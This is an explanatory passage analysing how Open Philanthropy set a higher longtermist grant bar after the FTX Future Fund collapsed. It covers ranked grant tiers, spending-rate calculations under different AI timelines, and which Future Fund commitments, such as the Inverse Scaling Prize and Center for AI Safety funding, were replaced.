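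Berger gave the organisation's own assessment in March 2024, writing that the call had led to "strong opportunities" across the whole catastrophic risk portfolio and that Open Philanthropy had stepped in to help some of the organisations the Future Fund had let down. Both statements could be true whether it had accepted a tenth of the applicants or most of them. Berger also said that grantmaking on catastrophic risks had not increased much in 2023, so Open Philanthropy probably did not add a large part of the Future Fund's spending to its own that year, though it may have made many of the rescue grants in late 2022 or cut other grants to pay for them.

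Cotra wrote in *New roles on my team* that by October 2023 she had recommended about as much funding for technical AI safety that year as Open Philanthropy had in all of 2022. Those sums include both ordinary grants and what she called "bailout grants", and they leave out biosecurity, AI policy and community building. Without the number of applications or the amount people asked for, outsiders cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy rejected the sizeable fraction of applications that Stern had warned about.

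## How past grants were ranked to set a higher bar

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers needed a new bar for longtermist grants before they could return to ordinary work. Karnofsky announced the end of the pause on 30 January 2023 and explained how he and the team leads had set the bar. They had ranked Open Philanthropy's past grants, estimated how much it could afford to spend each year, and chosen a cutoff in the ranking that fit the budget. He called this "a very messy, pragmatic exercise" and planned to improve on it.

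Open Philanthropy had previously needed such a cutoff less. Berger wrote in May 2023 that the number and size of good opportunities had historically limited its longtermist spending more than money had. A funder in that position can judge each request largely on its own. Once good requests cost more than it can spend, it has to compare each one with other uses of the same money.

### Ranking 18 months of grants

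Each team lead ranked their team's grants from the previous 18 months, using rough numerical estimates of impact and grantmakers' intuitions. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leads but adding some judgements of his own. The merged ranking was probably less reliable than the separate lists, because a biosecurity specialist, for example, may know which of two pandemic grants is better without knowing whether either is better than a grant for AI research.

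The ranking covered nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the period, and some grants by defunct funders linked to FTX. Karnofsky did not explain why he included the outside grants, but their recipients were now applying to Open Philanthropy, and leaving them out would have made its money seem less scarce than it was.

He had, in effect, asked the team leads to imagine that they could make only one of two grants, and to rank their choice higher. This is close to ranking by impact per dollar, but it favors large grants more. For example, say a $10 million grant does 20 units of good per $1,000, a $10,000 grant does 22, and any money left over would go to projects that do 10. Ranking by impact per dollar would put the small grant first, but a funder allowed only one should choose the large grant, because giving it up would shift almost $10 million to projects half as good.

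Karnofsky at first preferred the only-one test for this reason. After a discussion with Stern, he decided that impact per dollar was better. He added that his instructions had been vague and that the rankers had probably used impact per dollar anyway. That measure does suit the purpose better. If the large grant were worth only 11 units per $1,000 and the small one 50, the only-one test would still rank the large grant first. A funder working down that list until its budget ran out could pay for a mediocre $10 million grant and then refuse an excellent $10,000 one.

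The team also split some grants into tranches and ranked each one separately, because the first million dollars may do far more for an organisation than the next. Suppose an organisation receives $3 million, and the first, second and third millions do 30, 15 and 6 units of good per $1,000. The whole grant averages 17 units, which clears a bar of 10. But the third million falls below the bar on its own, so the funder should offer $2 million. A higher bar could therefore lead to smaller grants as well as fewer of them.

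### How much to spend each year

The ranking let Karnofsky see which past grants any given total budget would have covered. To choose the budget, he and his colleagues estimated the yearly spending that would use up Open Philanthropy's longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. This time frame was consistent with the donors' plans, since Karnofsky had written in November that Tuna and Moskovitz expected to give away nearly all their resources within their lifetimes.

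The calculation is the one a bank uses for a mortgage, with the funder in the bank's place. Let K be the starting capital, r the yearly return after inflation and S the amount spent at the end of each year. After one year the funder has K(1 + r) − S. After n years it has

K(1 + r)^n − S × [(1 + r)^n − 1] / r.

The money runs out when this reaches zero, which gives

S / K = r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)].

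At a 5% return, (1.05)^20 is about 2.65, so a funder that spends all its money over 20 years can spend 0.05 / (1 − 0.377), or 8.0% of its starting capital, each year. Over 50 years, (1.05)^50 is about 11.5 and the rate is 0.05 / (1 − 0.087), or 5.5%. Both rates match the figures Karnofsky gave in a footnote. A funder that spends no more than its return never runs out. The table also gives the rates for shorter periods and a lower return.

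| Years until the money runs out | Yearly spending at a 5% return | Yearly spending at a 2% return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% of starting capital | 21.2% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| 20 | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Never | 5.0% or less | 2.0% or less |

Karnofsky wrote that the difference between spending the money over 20 years and over 50 was not huge in yearly terms. A funder on the 20-year plan spends about 46% more each year than one on the 50-year plan if investments return 5%, and 92% more if they return 2%. His remark therefore depends on fairly good investment returns, which Open Philanthropy did not have in 2022.

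The budget also depended on how much of Open Philanthropy's capital counted as longtermist. Karnofsky assumed 30% to 50%, and called this conservative because an ongoing review might put the share above 50%. Moving from 30% to 50% raises the budget by two thirds, more than moving from the 50-year plan to the 20-year one. Together, the two choices allow annual longtermist spending of 1.6% to 4.0% of all Open Philanthropy's assets.

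### Where they drew the line

Karnofsky and his colleagues divided the merged list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They calculated what they would spend if they funded everything in tier 2 or better, tier 3 or better, and so on. After considering a few possibilities, they broadly agreed, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better.

Open Philanthropy would fund tier 5 grants only if investigating them did not take a huge amount of staff time. Staff also had to be wary of implying that support would continue for many years, because Open Philanthropy might stop funding tier 5 if the number of good projects kept growing.

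| Rank of grant | Share of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist dollars | Treatment under the new guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 or better | About 40% | Fund |
| Tier 5 | About 30% | Fund if the conditions hold |
| Below tier 5 | About 30% | Normally decline |

Under the new rule, Open Philanthropy would have funded between 40% and 70% of its past grantmaking, measured in dollars. Karnofsky offered 55% as a reasonable single estimate, which assumes that half of the tier 5 money would meet the conditions. These percentages exclude the FTX-linked grants on the list. Karnofsky added that missing the new, much higher bar did not make the other 45% bad grants.

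The line also left room for spending to roughly double before, Karnofsky wrote, it would be on course to exhaust the capital in about 20 years. That pace is 8% of the capital a year, so he was apparently starting from about 4%, which is below even the 50-year rate. For example, suppose a funder has $1 billion, earns 5% a year and spends $40 million in the first year. If its spending grows by 26% a year, it reaches $80 million in the fourth year. The funder still has almost exactly $1 billion then, because its returns have covered the earlier grants, and it can spend $80 million a year for another 20 years.

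This fits Karnofsky's working assumption that good projects would grow faster than capital for only a few years, and then perhaps at the same rate. Open Philanthropy would aim to spend its capital within about 20 years and hope that other funders had arrived by then.

The rule given to grant investigators relied on examples. They had to know some grants near the bottom of tier 4 and judge whether a new request offered at least as much for the money. This is practical for someone who has worked on such grants, but an applicant who has never seen the list cannot use the rule. Karnofsky gave this as his reason for not saying more in public about where the bar was.

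### What the percentages meant for applicants

Belfield's total is about $235 million, from 142 grants in the public database. Applied to that total, the percentages imply that about $94 million would have qualified at tier 4 or better and about $165 million at tier 5 or better. The 55% estimate comes to $129 million.

The ten largest grants on Belfield's list also happen to total $129 million. If only those ten had cleared the new bar, Open Philanthropy would have kept 55% of its dollars, exactly as Karnofsky estimated, but rejected 132 of its 142 grants. If every grant except those ten had cleared it, Open Philanthropy would have kept 45% of its dollars, still within his range, and rejected only ten grants. Both cases are very unlikely, but an outsider with only the published figures cannot rule out that 7% or 93% of past grants cleared the bar.

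A single decision could change the percentages substantially because the grants varied so much in size. The largest, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that works on AI policy, made up nearly 17% of the total. The smallest was $2,400. The average without the ten largest grants was about $800,000, still far more than an individual would usually request.

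Counting database entries is also unreliable, because some entries cover many people. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy had used open calls in 2022 to find hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects, but Belfield found only 142 entries for a longer period. One of them, for $14.5 million, paid for a set of AI alignment projects. A student could not have learned from the dollar totals or the number of entries how people with similar applications had fared.

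Rubi J. Hudson asked Karnofsky for either a breakdown between individuals and organisations or a statement that the change had affected both equally, but nobody answered. The condition on staff time could have favoured either group. A modest request from one person may take only a few hours to check, but those hours cost more relative to the grant. If checking takes $2,000 worth of staff time, that is 10% of a $20,000 grant and 0.1% of a $2 million one.

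Belfield suggested, very roughly, that a new project would now have to rank above the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months. That is a little too strict, because if 55% of past dollars qualified, the bar was slightly below the middle dollar on the list. The average may have been well above the middle, since a few exceptional grants can pull an average up. The percentages also did not measure an applicant's chances, because the list contained only requests that some funder had already approved. Karnofsky still encouraged people to apply if in doubt, because he had seen strong applicants underestimate their own proposals.

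### Why they used a budget

In theory, Karnofsky would have preferred to have staff estimate how much each grant improved the long-run future per dollar, perhaps using the reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe as a rough measure. Staff would also estimate this for grants not yet available, then identify the weakest grant that Open Philanthropy would ever make. Open Philanthropy would fund any better request in place of that "last grant".

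If a funder knew every present and future opportunity, the two methods would give the same result, because the last grant its budget could cover would also mark the minimum value. The results differ when one year's opportunities are unusual. Suppose a funder has set aside $100 million for this year and expects its last grant in future years to do 12 units of good per $1,000. This year it receives $200 million of requests that would do at least 20 units per $1,000. With a value-based bar, it should fund them all and make up the extra $100 million by cutting weaker grants in later years. If it keeps to the fixed budget instead, it raises the bar until half the requests fail, then spends the money it saved on worse projects.

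Late 2022 may have been an unusually good time to make grants, since the FTX Future Fund's collapse had left many projects looking for funding at once. Jakob argued for a temporary increase in spending on these grounds. A bar based on a budget can allow for such an increase only if someone raises the budget. Karnofsky's team had chosen its budget by looking at capital and time horizons, though it could change the budget later.

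A value-based bar requires estimates that are hard to make well. Karnofsky had made or seen several attempts, and none had led to recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to prefer to his informal judgement. He did not think the approach hopeless, but doing it well enough to change decisions would take much more time, which he preferred to spend finding and assessing grants. This was a sensible choice, given that staff needed guidance within weeks. An estimate of how much a research fellowship reduces the risk of extinction could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, while the annual budget was probably uncertain by a factor of two or three.

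For the same reason, Karnofsky could not say how much the bar had risen when Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good as before. The rankings were ordinal, meaning that they only put grants in order, and calculating a multiple requires cardinal estimates of how good each grant was.

The 55% figure doesn't show how much the bar rose, because that depends on how widely the grants varied in value. Suppose the old bar was 10 units of good per $1,000 and Open Philanthropy had spread its dollars evenly over grants worth between 10 and 20 units. Cutting the least valuable 45% of spending would raise the bar to 14.5, an increase of less than half. If the grants had ranged from 10 to 100 units, the same cut would raise it to 50.5, about five times the old level. Berger later said that grants in this portfolio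 varied widely, with some far above the bar, which suggests a large increase. In global health, where staff did have a common unit, he could report that the bar had roughly doubled.

### A higher bar without lower spending

Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years because many more good projects now had no other funder. If Open Philanthropy funded only 55% of what it used to, the pool of similar opportunities would have to be about 1.8 times as large to keep spending level. Part of that growth came immediately, when the Future Fund's grantees lost their funding.

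The rest would have to come from new projects. Berger estimated in March 2024 that opportunities above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, though there were early signs of a slowdown. At that rate, growth would make up for the lost 45% in about a year and a half, even without the stranded grantees. Spending on catastrophic risks stayed roughly level in 2023, in line with the cautious end of Karnofsky's forecast. Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar when it reviewed its priorities that year.

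Open Philanthropy never published the size of its longtermist capital, but the forecast also allows a very rough guess. Belfield's total works out to about $157 million a year, and 55% of that is $86 million. If spending under the new rule was between these two figures and was about 4% of the longtermist capital, that capital was between $2 billion and $4 billion. The guess relies on an incomplete public database and a quite literal reading of Karnofsky's "roughly double".

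### Whether to publish the tiers

The most popular comment on the announcement asked Open Philanthropy to publish the whole tiered list. Its author, weeatquince, had experience with Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities. GiveWell tells people whether global health programmes meet its bar, and had recently invited criticism of its reasoning. According to weeatquince, this openness helped researchers at Charity Entrepreneurship tell whether a new health charity was likely to find funding, but they could not tell this for a biosecurity project, which made them and potential founders more hesitant to start one.

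weeatquince also thought that other donors could use the tiers to find good work that Open Philanthropy had undervalued. A public critique of another longtermist fund, which weeatquince had written from its published grants, had already led some donors to look into the policy work it was neglecting.

Another commenter, Aleks_K, warned that readers would treat a tier as a verdict on an organisation, although Open Philanthropy had judged only one grant to it, and sometimes only part of a grant. Readers also would not see the private information behind the judgement. Organisations would ask for explanations, and the community would end up with official first-class and second-class members. weeatquince suggested removing the names and exact amounts, but admitted that readers might still be able to identify the organisations.

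The list may also have been too rough to publish. A commenter named Jason pointed out that staff had compiled it quickly and for one purpose, so they had little reason to sort carefully between tiers 1 and 2. He advised treating each ranking as accurate to within one tier, and guessed that the bottom of tier 4 was not much better than the top of tier 5. An error of one tier would matter even to Open Philanthropy, since a grant wrongly placed in tier 5 lost its near-automatic approval.

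The heads of Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute volunteered to let Open Philanthropy publish their tiers. Two of them said explicitly that it could do so even if the result was poor or of uncertain use. Jonas Vollmer made the same offer for the Atlas Fellowship but withdrew it five days later because he did not trust forum readers to interpret the numbers correctly. Belfield estimated that asking everyone would mean contacting 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to see and dispute their tier before agreeing. David Manheim thought half a dozen examples would provide more than 90% of the value.

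Volunteers would not have been a representative sample. One commenter said he would happily share the tier of any organisation he founded in future, "but only if the tier is pretty good". Even so, Manheim's proposal fits how the bar worked. Investigators compared new requests with particular tier 4 grants, so a few published examples from near the bar would have let applicants make a rough version of the same comparison.

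Several people made the smaller request that Open Philanthropy tell each grantee its tier privately. Most of Aleks_K's objections concern how the public would interpret the list, so they are much weaker against private notice. An organisation whose last grant was below tier 5 could have started looking for another donor months before its renewal. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities believed that Open Philanthropy was not telling grantees their tiers. Karnofsky returned to the discussion in March and answered other questions, but not this one. Staff would have spent some time arguing with grantees over their tiers, but private notice would probably have been worth it for organisations that got most of their income from Open Philanthropy.

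### Short AI timelines and a long horizon

Cirstea questioned the assumption behind the whole budget by asking about spending the AI money within five to ten years. At a 5% return, that would mean spending 13% to 23% of the capital each year, rather than the 5.5% to 8% Karnofsky used as anchors. Robi Rahman added that it made no sense to pay for 50 years of safety research if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, would arrive in 20. A funder who believed that should spend its AI money now, or invest in something that would still be useful after AGI arrived. Dickens doubted the forecast Cirstea had cited, because its definition of AGI was so weak that a system might meet it well before AI became dangerously powerful.

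In his reply, Karnofsky did not dispute that AI might come soon. He wanted to keep capital for a period he called a "crunch time", and thought that even a 10% to 25% chance of AI arriving later was some reason not to spend quickly. A funder that is 80% sure AGI will arrive within ten years, and spends everything in that time, has by its own estimate a 20% chance of running out of money before AGI arrives.

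About five months before that reply, Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate the right pace of spending. Their model has one funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can buy safety research, buy influence over how companies and governments develop AI, or leave the money to grow. Extra spending in the same year brings diminishing returns, and influence becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. As the funder accumulates research and influence, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

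Under the best guesses for these inputs, the funder should spend at least 5% of its capital a year, about 12% in a middle case, and up to 35% if AGI is likely by about 2030 and hard to make safe. Its actual spending was estimated at 3% or less.

Cook and Corlouer's model included a version of Karnofsky's crunch time, which they called a fire alarm, when the funder learns that AGI is close and spends its remaining money. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months improved its results by 36%. When Karnofsky posted his reply, Cook agreed that it was consistent with this work. But Cook and Corlouer had found, to their surprise, that the prospect of an alarm raised the best spending rate. On their assumptions, the value of having money late justifies keeping a reserve, but not spending slowly in the meantime.

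The forum post *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* had advised spending much less, about 3% a year once the median date for AGI was within a few decades, and even less if that date passed without AGI. One likely reason for the difference is that the funder in that model also values money left over after AGI arrives, which it can spend on other good things. Cook and Corlouer gave such money no value of its own. They also assumed that the community's capital was growing by 20% a year, slowing to 8.5% over a decade, which soon looked optimistic. A lower growth rate reduced their recommended spending, but not to the level of actual spending they observed.

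Karnofsky's starting rate of about 4% was closer to the lower estimate. The rate also covered biosecurity and community building, so it is only loosely comparable to models of AI spending. But if he had accepted even Cook and Corlouer's middle case for the AI part of the portfolio, that part's budget would have been about three times as large, and the bar presumably lower.

Open Philanthropy's leaders later moved towards faster spending. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that the pace of spending on technical AI safety research in 2024, when roughly $50 million was committed, had been "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier technical grants, not the bar or the 20-to-50-year horizon. He still considered it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. In Coefficient Giving's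 *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he described Good Ventures as eager to accelerate and reported that technical AI safety grants had more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million.

The organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It gave shorter AI timelines as one reason for the increase, and now has a team that plans specifically for AGI within a few years.

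Karnofsky could fairly claim some of this as support. The money Open Philanthropy held back in 2023 was still available when its staff had a clearer idea of what to fund, and some of the other donors he had hoped for were arriving. But Coefficient Giving argued in 2026 that money now is worth more to an organisation than money in two years, because hiring and planning take time. That was also true in 2023, when much of the field had just lost its second-largest funder. For AI safety at least, Cirstea's objection has held up better than the horizon he questioned.

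## Which Future Fund commitments were replaced

Open Philanthropy did not publish a list of the Future Fund commitments it took over, so outsiders have to compare the two funders' public grants. A later grant to the same recipient is weak evidence that it replaced a Future Fund commitment, because Open Philanthropy had supported many Future Fund grantees before November 2022 and would probably have kept funding some of them anyway. Outsiders can confirm a replacement only if the recipient or Open Philanthropy says that one grant took the place of the other.

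By that standard, Open Philanthropy clearly replaced one commitment, the prize money for an AI research contest. Several organisations received Open Philanthropy grants after the collapse, and others carried on with savings or money from other donors. One student left his doctorate at Cambridge because he could not find another funder.

### Comparing the two lists

A copy of the Future Fund's public list from late July 2022 contains 112 awards, fewer than half of the 262 the fund had made by the end of June. Regrants are especially underrepresented, with only 46 in the copy, although regrantors had made 168 by June. The copy also omits a $125,000 grant from May to CEEALAR, a charity in Blackpool that houses people working on effective altruism projects. A comparison based on this copy will therefore miss many grantees, particularly individuals with small grants.

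Open Philanthropy's database has at least 24 grants for AI and community building from November and December 2022. Some went to Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Of the rest, six went to recipients or projects that were also on the copy of the Future Fund's list.

| Recipient or project | Future Fund award | Open Philanthropy grant, late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
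| Atlas Fellowship | $5 million for scholarships and a summer programme | $1.8 million for general support |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $100,000 for an operations employee | $100,000 for general support |
| BERI | As above | $2.05 million for a training programme in AI safety research |
| AI Safety Support | $200,000 for general funding | $1.54 million for the same training programme |
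| Apart Research | $95,000 to set up the organisation | $89,000 for AI safety hackathons |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 for prizes | $49,500 for the contest |

Open Philanthropy's $100,000 grant to BERI, which helps university research groups with administration, does not appear to have replaced the $100,000 BERI received from the Future Fund. The Future Fund meant its money to pay for a second operations employee, while Open Philanthropy gave general support. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — General Support (2022)* describes the grant as following Open Philanthropy's support of January 2020 and does not mention the Future Fund.

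A matching amount is weak evidence that an Open Philanthropy grant replaced a Future Fund award. At least six awards on the Future Fund's list were for exactly $100,000, so some matches could be coincidence. The two funders had also given similar amounts to the same recipient several times before FTX failed. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented high school students, received $5 million from each. Non-trivial, which helps students plan their careers, received $1 million from the Future Fund and $1,005,000 from Open Philanthropy. The Prometheus Science Bowl, a student competition, received $100,000 from the Future Fund and $97,500 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy made all three of its grants between February and July 2022, so they could not have been replacements.

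The training programme is also unlikely to be a case of replacement, since Open Philanthropy had already given BERI $1 million for it in April 2022. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants to other Future Fund grantees came too early to be replacements. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, had a $2 million award from the Future Fund, and Open Philanthropy gave it $4.5 million in September 2022, two months before the collapse.

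### The prize that Open Philanthropy took over

The Inverse Scaling Prize went to people who found tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Larger models usually do better, so the exceptions may reveal flaws in how developers train models. In one winning task, a model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to end it with "fonder" instead.

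The organisers worked on behalf of FAR AI, a nonprofit research group, and had announced that the Future Fund was providing the prize money. The $250,000 would have covered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The contest closed on 27 October 2022, two weeks before the Future Fund's team resigned, so the contestants had finished their work before the funding was lost.

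In December, Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI $49,500 for the prize. Its description of the grant doesn't mention FTX, but in the organisers' paper, *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) made the change of funder clear by thanking Open Philanthropy for funding the prize.

Open Philanthropy needed only a fifth of the original sum because the judges did not think any entry deserved a grand or second prize. From 99 submissions they chose 11 for third prizes, one more than planned. Eleven prizes of $5,000 would have cost $55,000, slightly more than the grant. The organisers had said they would pay only winners eligible for prize money, which may explain the difference.

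A commitment listed at $250,000 thus cost less than $50,000 to honor. Most of the Future Fund's commitments were ordinary grants, not prizes, and would not have become less expensive in this way. But some grantees had probably already received an instalment or could manage with less, so the total of the public list would overstate the cost of replacing every commitment.

Prizes for finished work are a difficult case for a funder that judges each request by what the grant would achieve. The entries already existed, so the benefit of paying had to be something else, perhaps keeping researchers willing to enter later contests. The organisers also still had to analyse the results. McKenzie and colleagues tested the winning tasks on models from several companies and found that most of the downward trends held across them, though some reversed in still larger models.

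### The Center for AI Safety

Open Philanthropy gave much larger sums to the Center for AI Safety, which does research, advocacy and training for new researchers. It made four grants to the center, totaling about $12.5 million, within a year of the collapse.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5.16 million | General support |
| February 2023 | $1.43 million | A philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes |
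| April 2023 | $4.03 million | General support |
| October 2023 | $1.87 million | Exit grant |

Neither Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* nor Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* describes its grant as a replacement. The copy of the Future Fund's list does not name the centre, so there is no original award to compare with these grants.

The February grant looks more like a replacement. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, it helped pay for prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference that had ended on 9 December. The Future Fund had promised $50,000 for prizes in one of the conference's competitions, on detecting hidden unwanted behaviour in neural networks. Open Philanthropy may well have been covering for the Future Fund, since the grant came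 two months after the conference. But Open Philanthropy did not say so, and it may have agreed to fund the prizes earlier and recorded the whole grant in February.

In October 2023 Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" to cover about one more year of the centre's operations. The centre had survived the loss of FTX's money with Open Philanthropy as a major donor, but less than a year later it had to plan for the end of Open Philanthropy's funding too.

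Another NeurIPS contest, MineRL BASALT, went ahead without any visible replacement funding. Teams in the contest use human feedback to train AI systems to carry out tasks in the video game Minecraft. The Future Fund had promised it $155,000, and the conference opened 17 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) credits the Future Fund, Microsoft and two others with financial support, so the fund had presumably paid at least part of its share. If it had not, Open Philanthropy would have been an obvious funder to ask, since it had given $70,000 for the 2021 contest, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MineRL BASALT Competition*.

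### A new contest in place of an old one

On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that improved its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Entries were due by 23 December. After the collapse, Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

Jordan Arel had spent a couple of weeks researching an entry and had planned another five, which would have ended just before the deadline (*Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, 2022). On 13 November, there was no way to know whether the entry could still win a prize.

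Forum users disagreed about whether this contest deserved special treatment. One user hoped that Open Philanthropy or someone else would offer at least smaller prizes, because the answers would influence how the whole community spent its money. Another replied that the contest had no better claim to funding than the Future Fund's other commitments, and that many projects that had lost promised funding were at least as good.

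Open Philanthropy announced its own contest for 2023. It said this was a new contest with a smaller prize pool, not a continuation of the Future Fund's, and it did not take on the Future Fund's debts. But it accepted work posted after 23 September 2022, the day the original contest opened, so people who had already written something could still use it.

The winners of Open Philanthropy's contest shared $225,000 in August 2023, according to its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*. The Future Fund had been willing to pay more than six times as much for a single entry. Anyone who finished by the original deadline waited about eight months for a result.

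### Organisations that had other money

The Future Fund had awarded Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, $700,000 for work on humanity's long-term prospects. Linch Zhang, who led its longtermism team, wrote in a review for the organisation that the team had spent about $721,000 in the first eleven months of 2022, mostly on pay for around five full-time staff. When the fund collapsed, the team had enough money from sources other than FTX to last until the end of 2023, so nobody had to leave immediately.

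Zhang's team changed its plans anyway. It had been looking for "megaprojects" that could usefully spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on reducing the risk of human extinction. Zhang estimated that the money available to effective altruists had roughly halved twice during 2022, mainly because of FTX but also because technology shares fell. Few donors could now pay for a megaproject even if the team found a good one. The team had intended to write 20 short studies of possible projects and had completed 13 when FTX failed.

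One idea was to build shelters in which some people could survive a catastrophe. Zhang still thought preliminary research on shelters was useful, but he now judged that building them fell below the funding bar, partly because less money was available and partly because he expected powerful AI sooner. Losing a likely future customer mattered more to his team than any unpaid instalment. He was considering whether to continue with smaller projects or merge the team into Rethink Priorities' AI governance group.

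Zhang had also been a regrantor for the Future Fund and had recommended 16 grants to 10 people and groups. He was sorry to have caused some of them large changes in their work and lives. He tried to contact them all and offered emotional and practical help, but his regranting budget no longer existed.

CEEALAR was in a more precarious position. The Future Fund gave it $125,000 in May 2022, the largest grant in its history and enough for about a year. Because that money had already been paid, Open Philanthropy had no unmet commitment to replace, but CEEALAR could no longer hope for a renewal. In a later appeal to donors, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, CEEALAR wrote that it was short of funding and needed £12,500 (about $15,500) a month to house an average of 20 people. At that rate, the Future Fund's grant would have lasted eight months.

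The centre survived because of other donors. In CEEALAR (2024), its staff thanked supporters who had stood by it despite its uncertain future, and announced another full year of funding from the EA Infrastructure Fund. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy had given that fund $4.9 million to distribute, so some of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached the centre indirectly, which a comparison of the two grant lists would not show.

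### University researchers

Howcroft found at least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each. She calculated that the fund had awarded more than $13 million to projects connected with universities, about a tenth of everything it had promised by June 2022.

An unnamed grantee told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That number is probably too high, because by June the Future Fund had made only 119 awards of less than $50,000, to recipients of every kind. Regrantors kept working after June, and some organisations used their grants to support students, but together they would have had to give awards of that size to many more students for the total to reach hundreds.

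Korbinian Kettnaker is the student whose losses are best documented. He began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022 and expected it to take four years. A Future Fund grant of $158,000 was meant to cover his fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived by November, but he thought it would come in time for his first bill.

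His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February. Reuters reported that he had been forced to drop out, although the arrangement allowed him to return.

With about $56,000 for one year of fees and stipend, Kettnaker could have stayed until the autumn while he looked for the rest. Open Philanthropy might have been able to help in time, since it invited applications eleven weeks before his deadline and aimed to answer most people within six. His subject, the philosophy of computer science, may have been a bigger obstacle than timing because it overlaps only partly with AI risk. Howcroft did not report whether Kettnaker applied, so it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy turned him down. Despite a promising start at a well-known university, he did not attract a new donor within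 three months.

Open Philanthropy supported academics in November and December 2022, including researchers at Northeastern and Purdue, but neither university is on the copy of the Future Fund's list.

### Vaccines, statistics and journalism

By June 2022, the Future Fund had awarded about $48 million to 95 recipients in areas other than AI, biological risks and effective altruism. Almost a third of this was a $15 million award to Longview, which advises donors and makes its own grants. Some of these projects might have interested Open Philanthropy's global health staff, but many, such as a $300,000 campaign for a different voting system in US elections, did not obviously fit its longtermist programmes.

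Even in biosecurity, the largest award is hard to trace. HelixNano, a startup, was to receive $10 million for early trials of a vaccine against all variants of COVID-19. This was an investment, not a grant, so the company could seek replacement money from commercial investors as well as philanthropists. HelixNano did not answer Kahn's questions in November 2022, so it is unclear how much it had received or whether it needed a replacement.

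Our World in Data, by contrast, had lost nothing, because its trustees had refused the Future Fund's $7.5 million.

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, lost money from a different part of Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, his family foundation Building a Stronger Future, which had promised it $5 million for reporting on pandemics and bioterrorism. According to Kahn, ProPublica received the first instalment in February 2022, but the foundation put the payments due in April 2023 and 2024 on hold. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would use other resources to continue the work. Kettnaker had no other resources to use, though his grant was a small fraction of what ProPublica stood to lose.

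### Which grantees found new money

These cases suggest that a grantee's other sources of income mattered more than the size of the lost award. Rethink Priorities and ProPublica could both absorb a large loss for a year or more, but Kettnaker could not manage a much smaller one, and CEEALAR's future remained uncertain until another funder supported it. Organisations also usually had staff who could approach several donors at once, whereas individuals often had to look for money while doing the original work.

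A project's subject probably also affected whether Open Philanthropy replaced its funding. Both contests in which Open Philanthropy clearly responded to a gap left by the Future Fund were about AI, and the Center for AI Safety, which received about $12.5 million, also works on AI. Cotra's account of working full-time on requests resulting from the collapse also supports this. But AI grants are also the easiest to trace. The 24 grants of late 2022 include no biosecurity projects, and HelixNano is too unusual to represent biosecurity projects in general.

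The lists are less informative about the size of the commitments that were replaced. The one confirmed replacement was small, but small grants are the most likely to be missing from both lists. Open Philanthropy did not name the people who had lost their funding and shared its $753,162 in career transition grants. Some may have received almost exactly what the Future Fund had promised them, and others just enough for a few months of job hunting.

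The total that Open Philanthropy replaced is therefore very uncertain. The $49,500 for the Inverse Scaling Prize is less than a thousandth of the roughly $90 million that the Future Fund may have left unpaid. Adding the career transition grants brings the figure to about $800,000, or nearly 1%. A broader count, which includes the six grants to overlapping recipients in late 2022 and the four to the Center for AI Safety, comes to about $18 million. Much of that would probably have gone to the same organisations even if FTX had survived, but the count also leaves out most of 2023, biosecurity and Effective Ventures.

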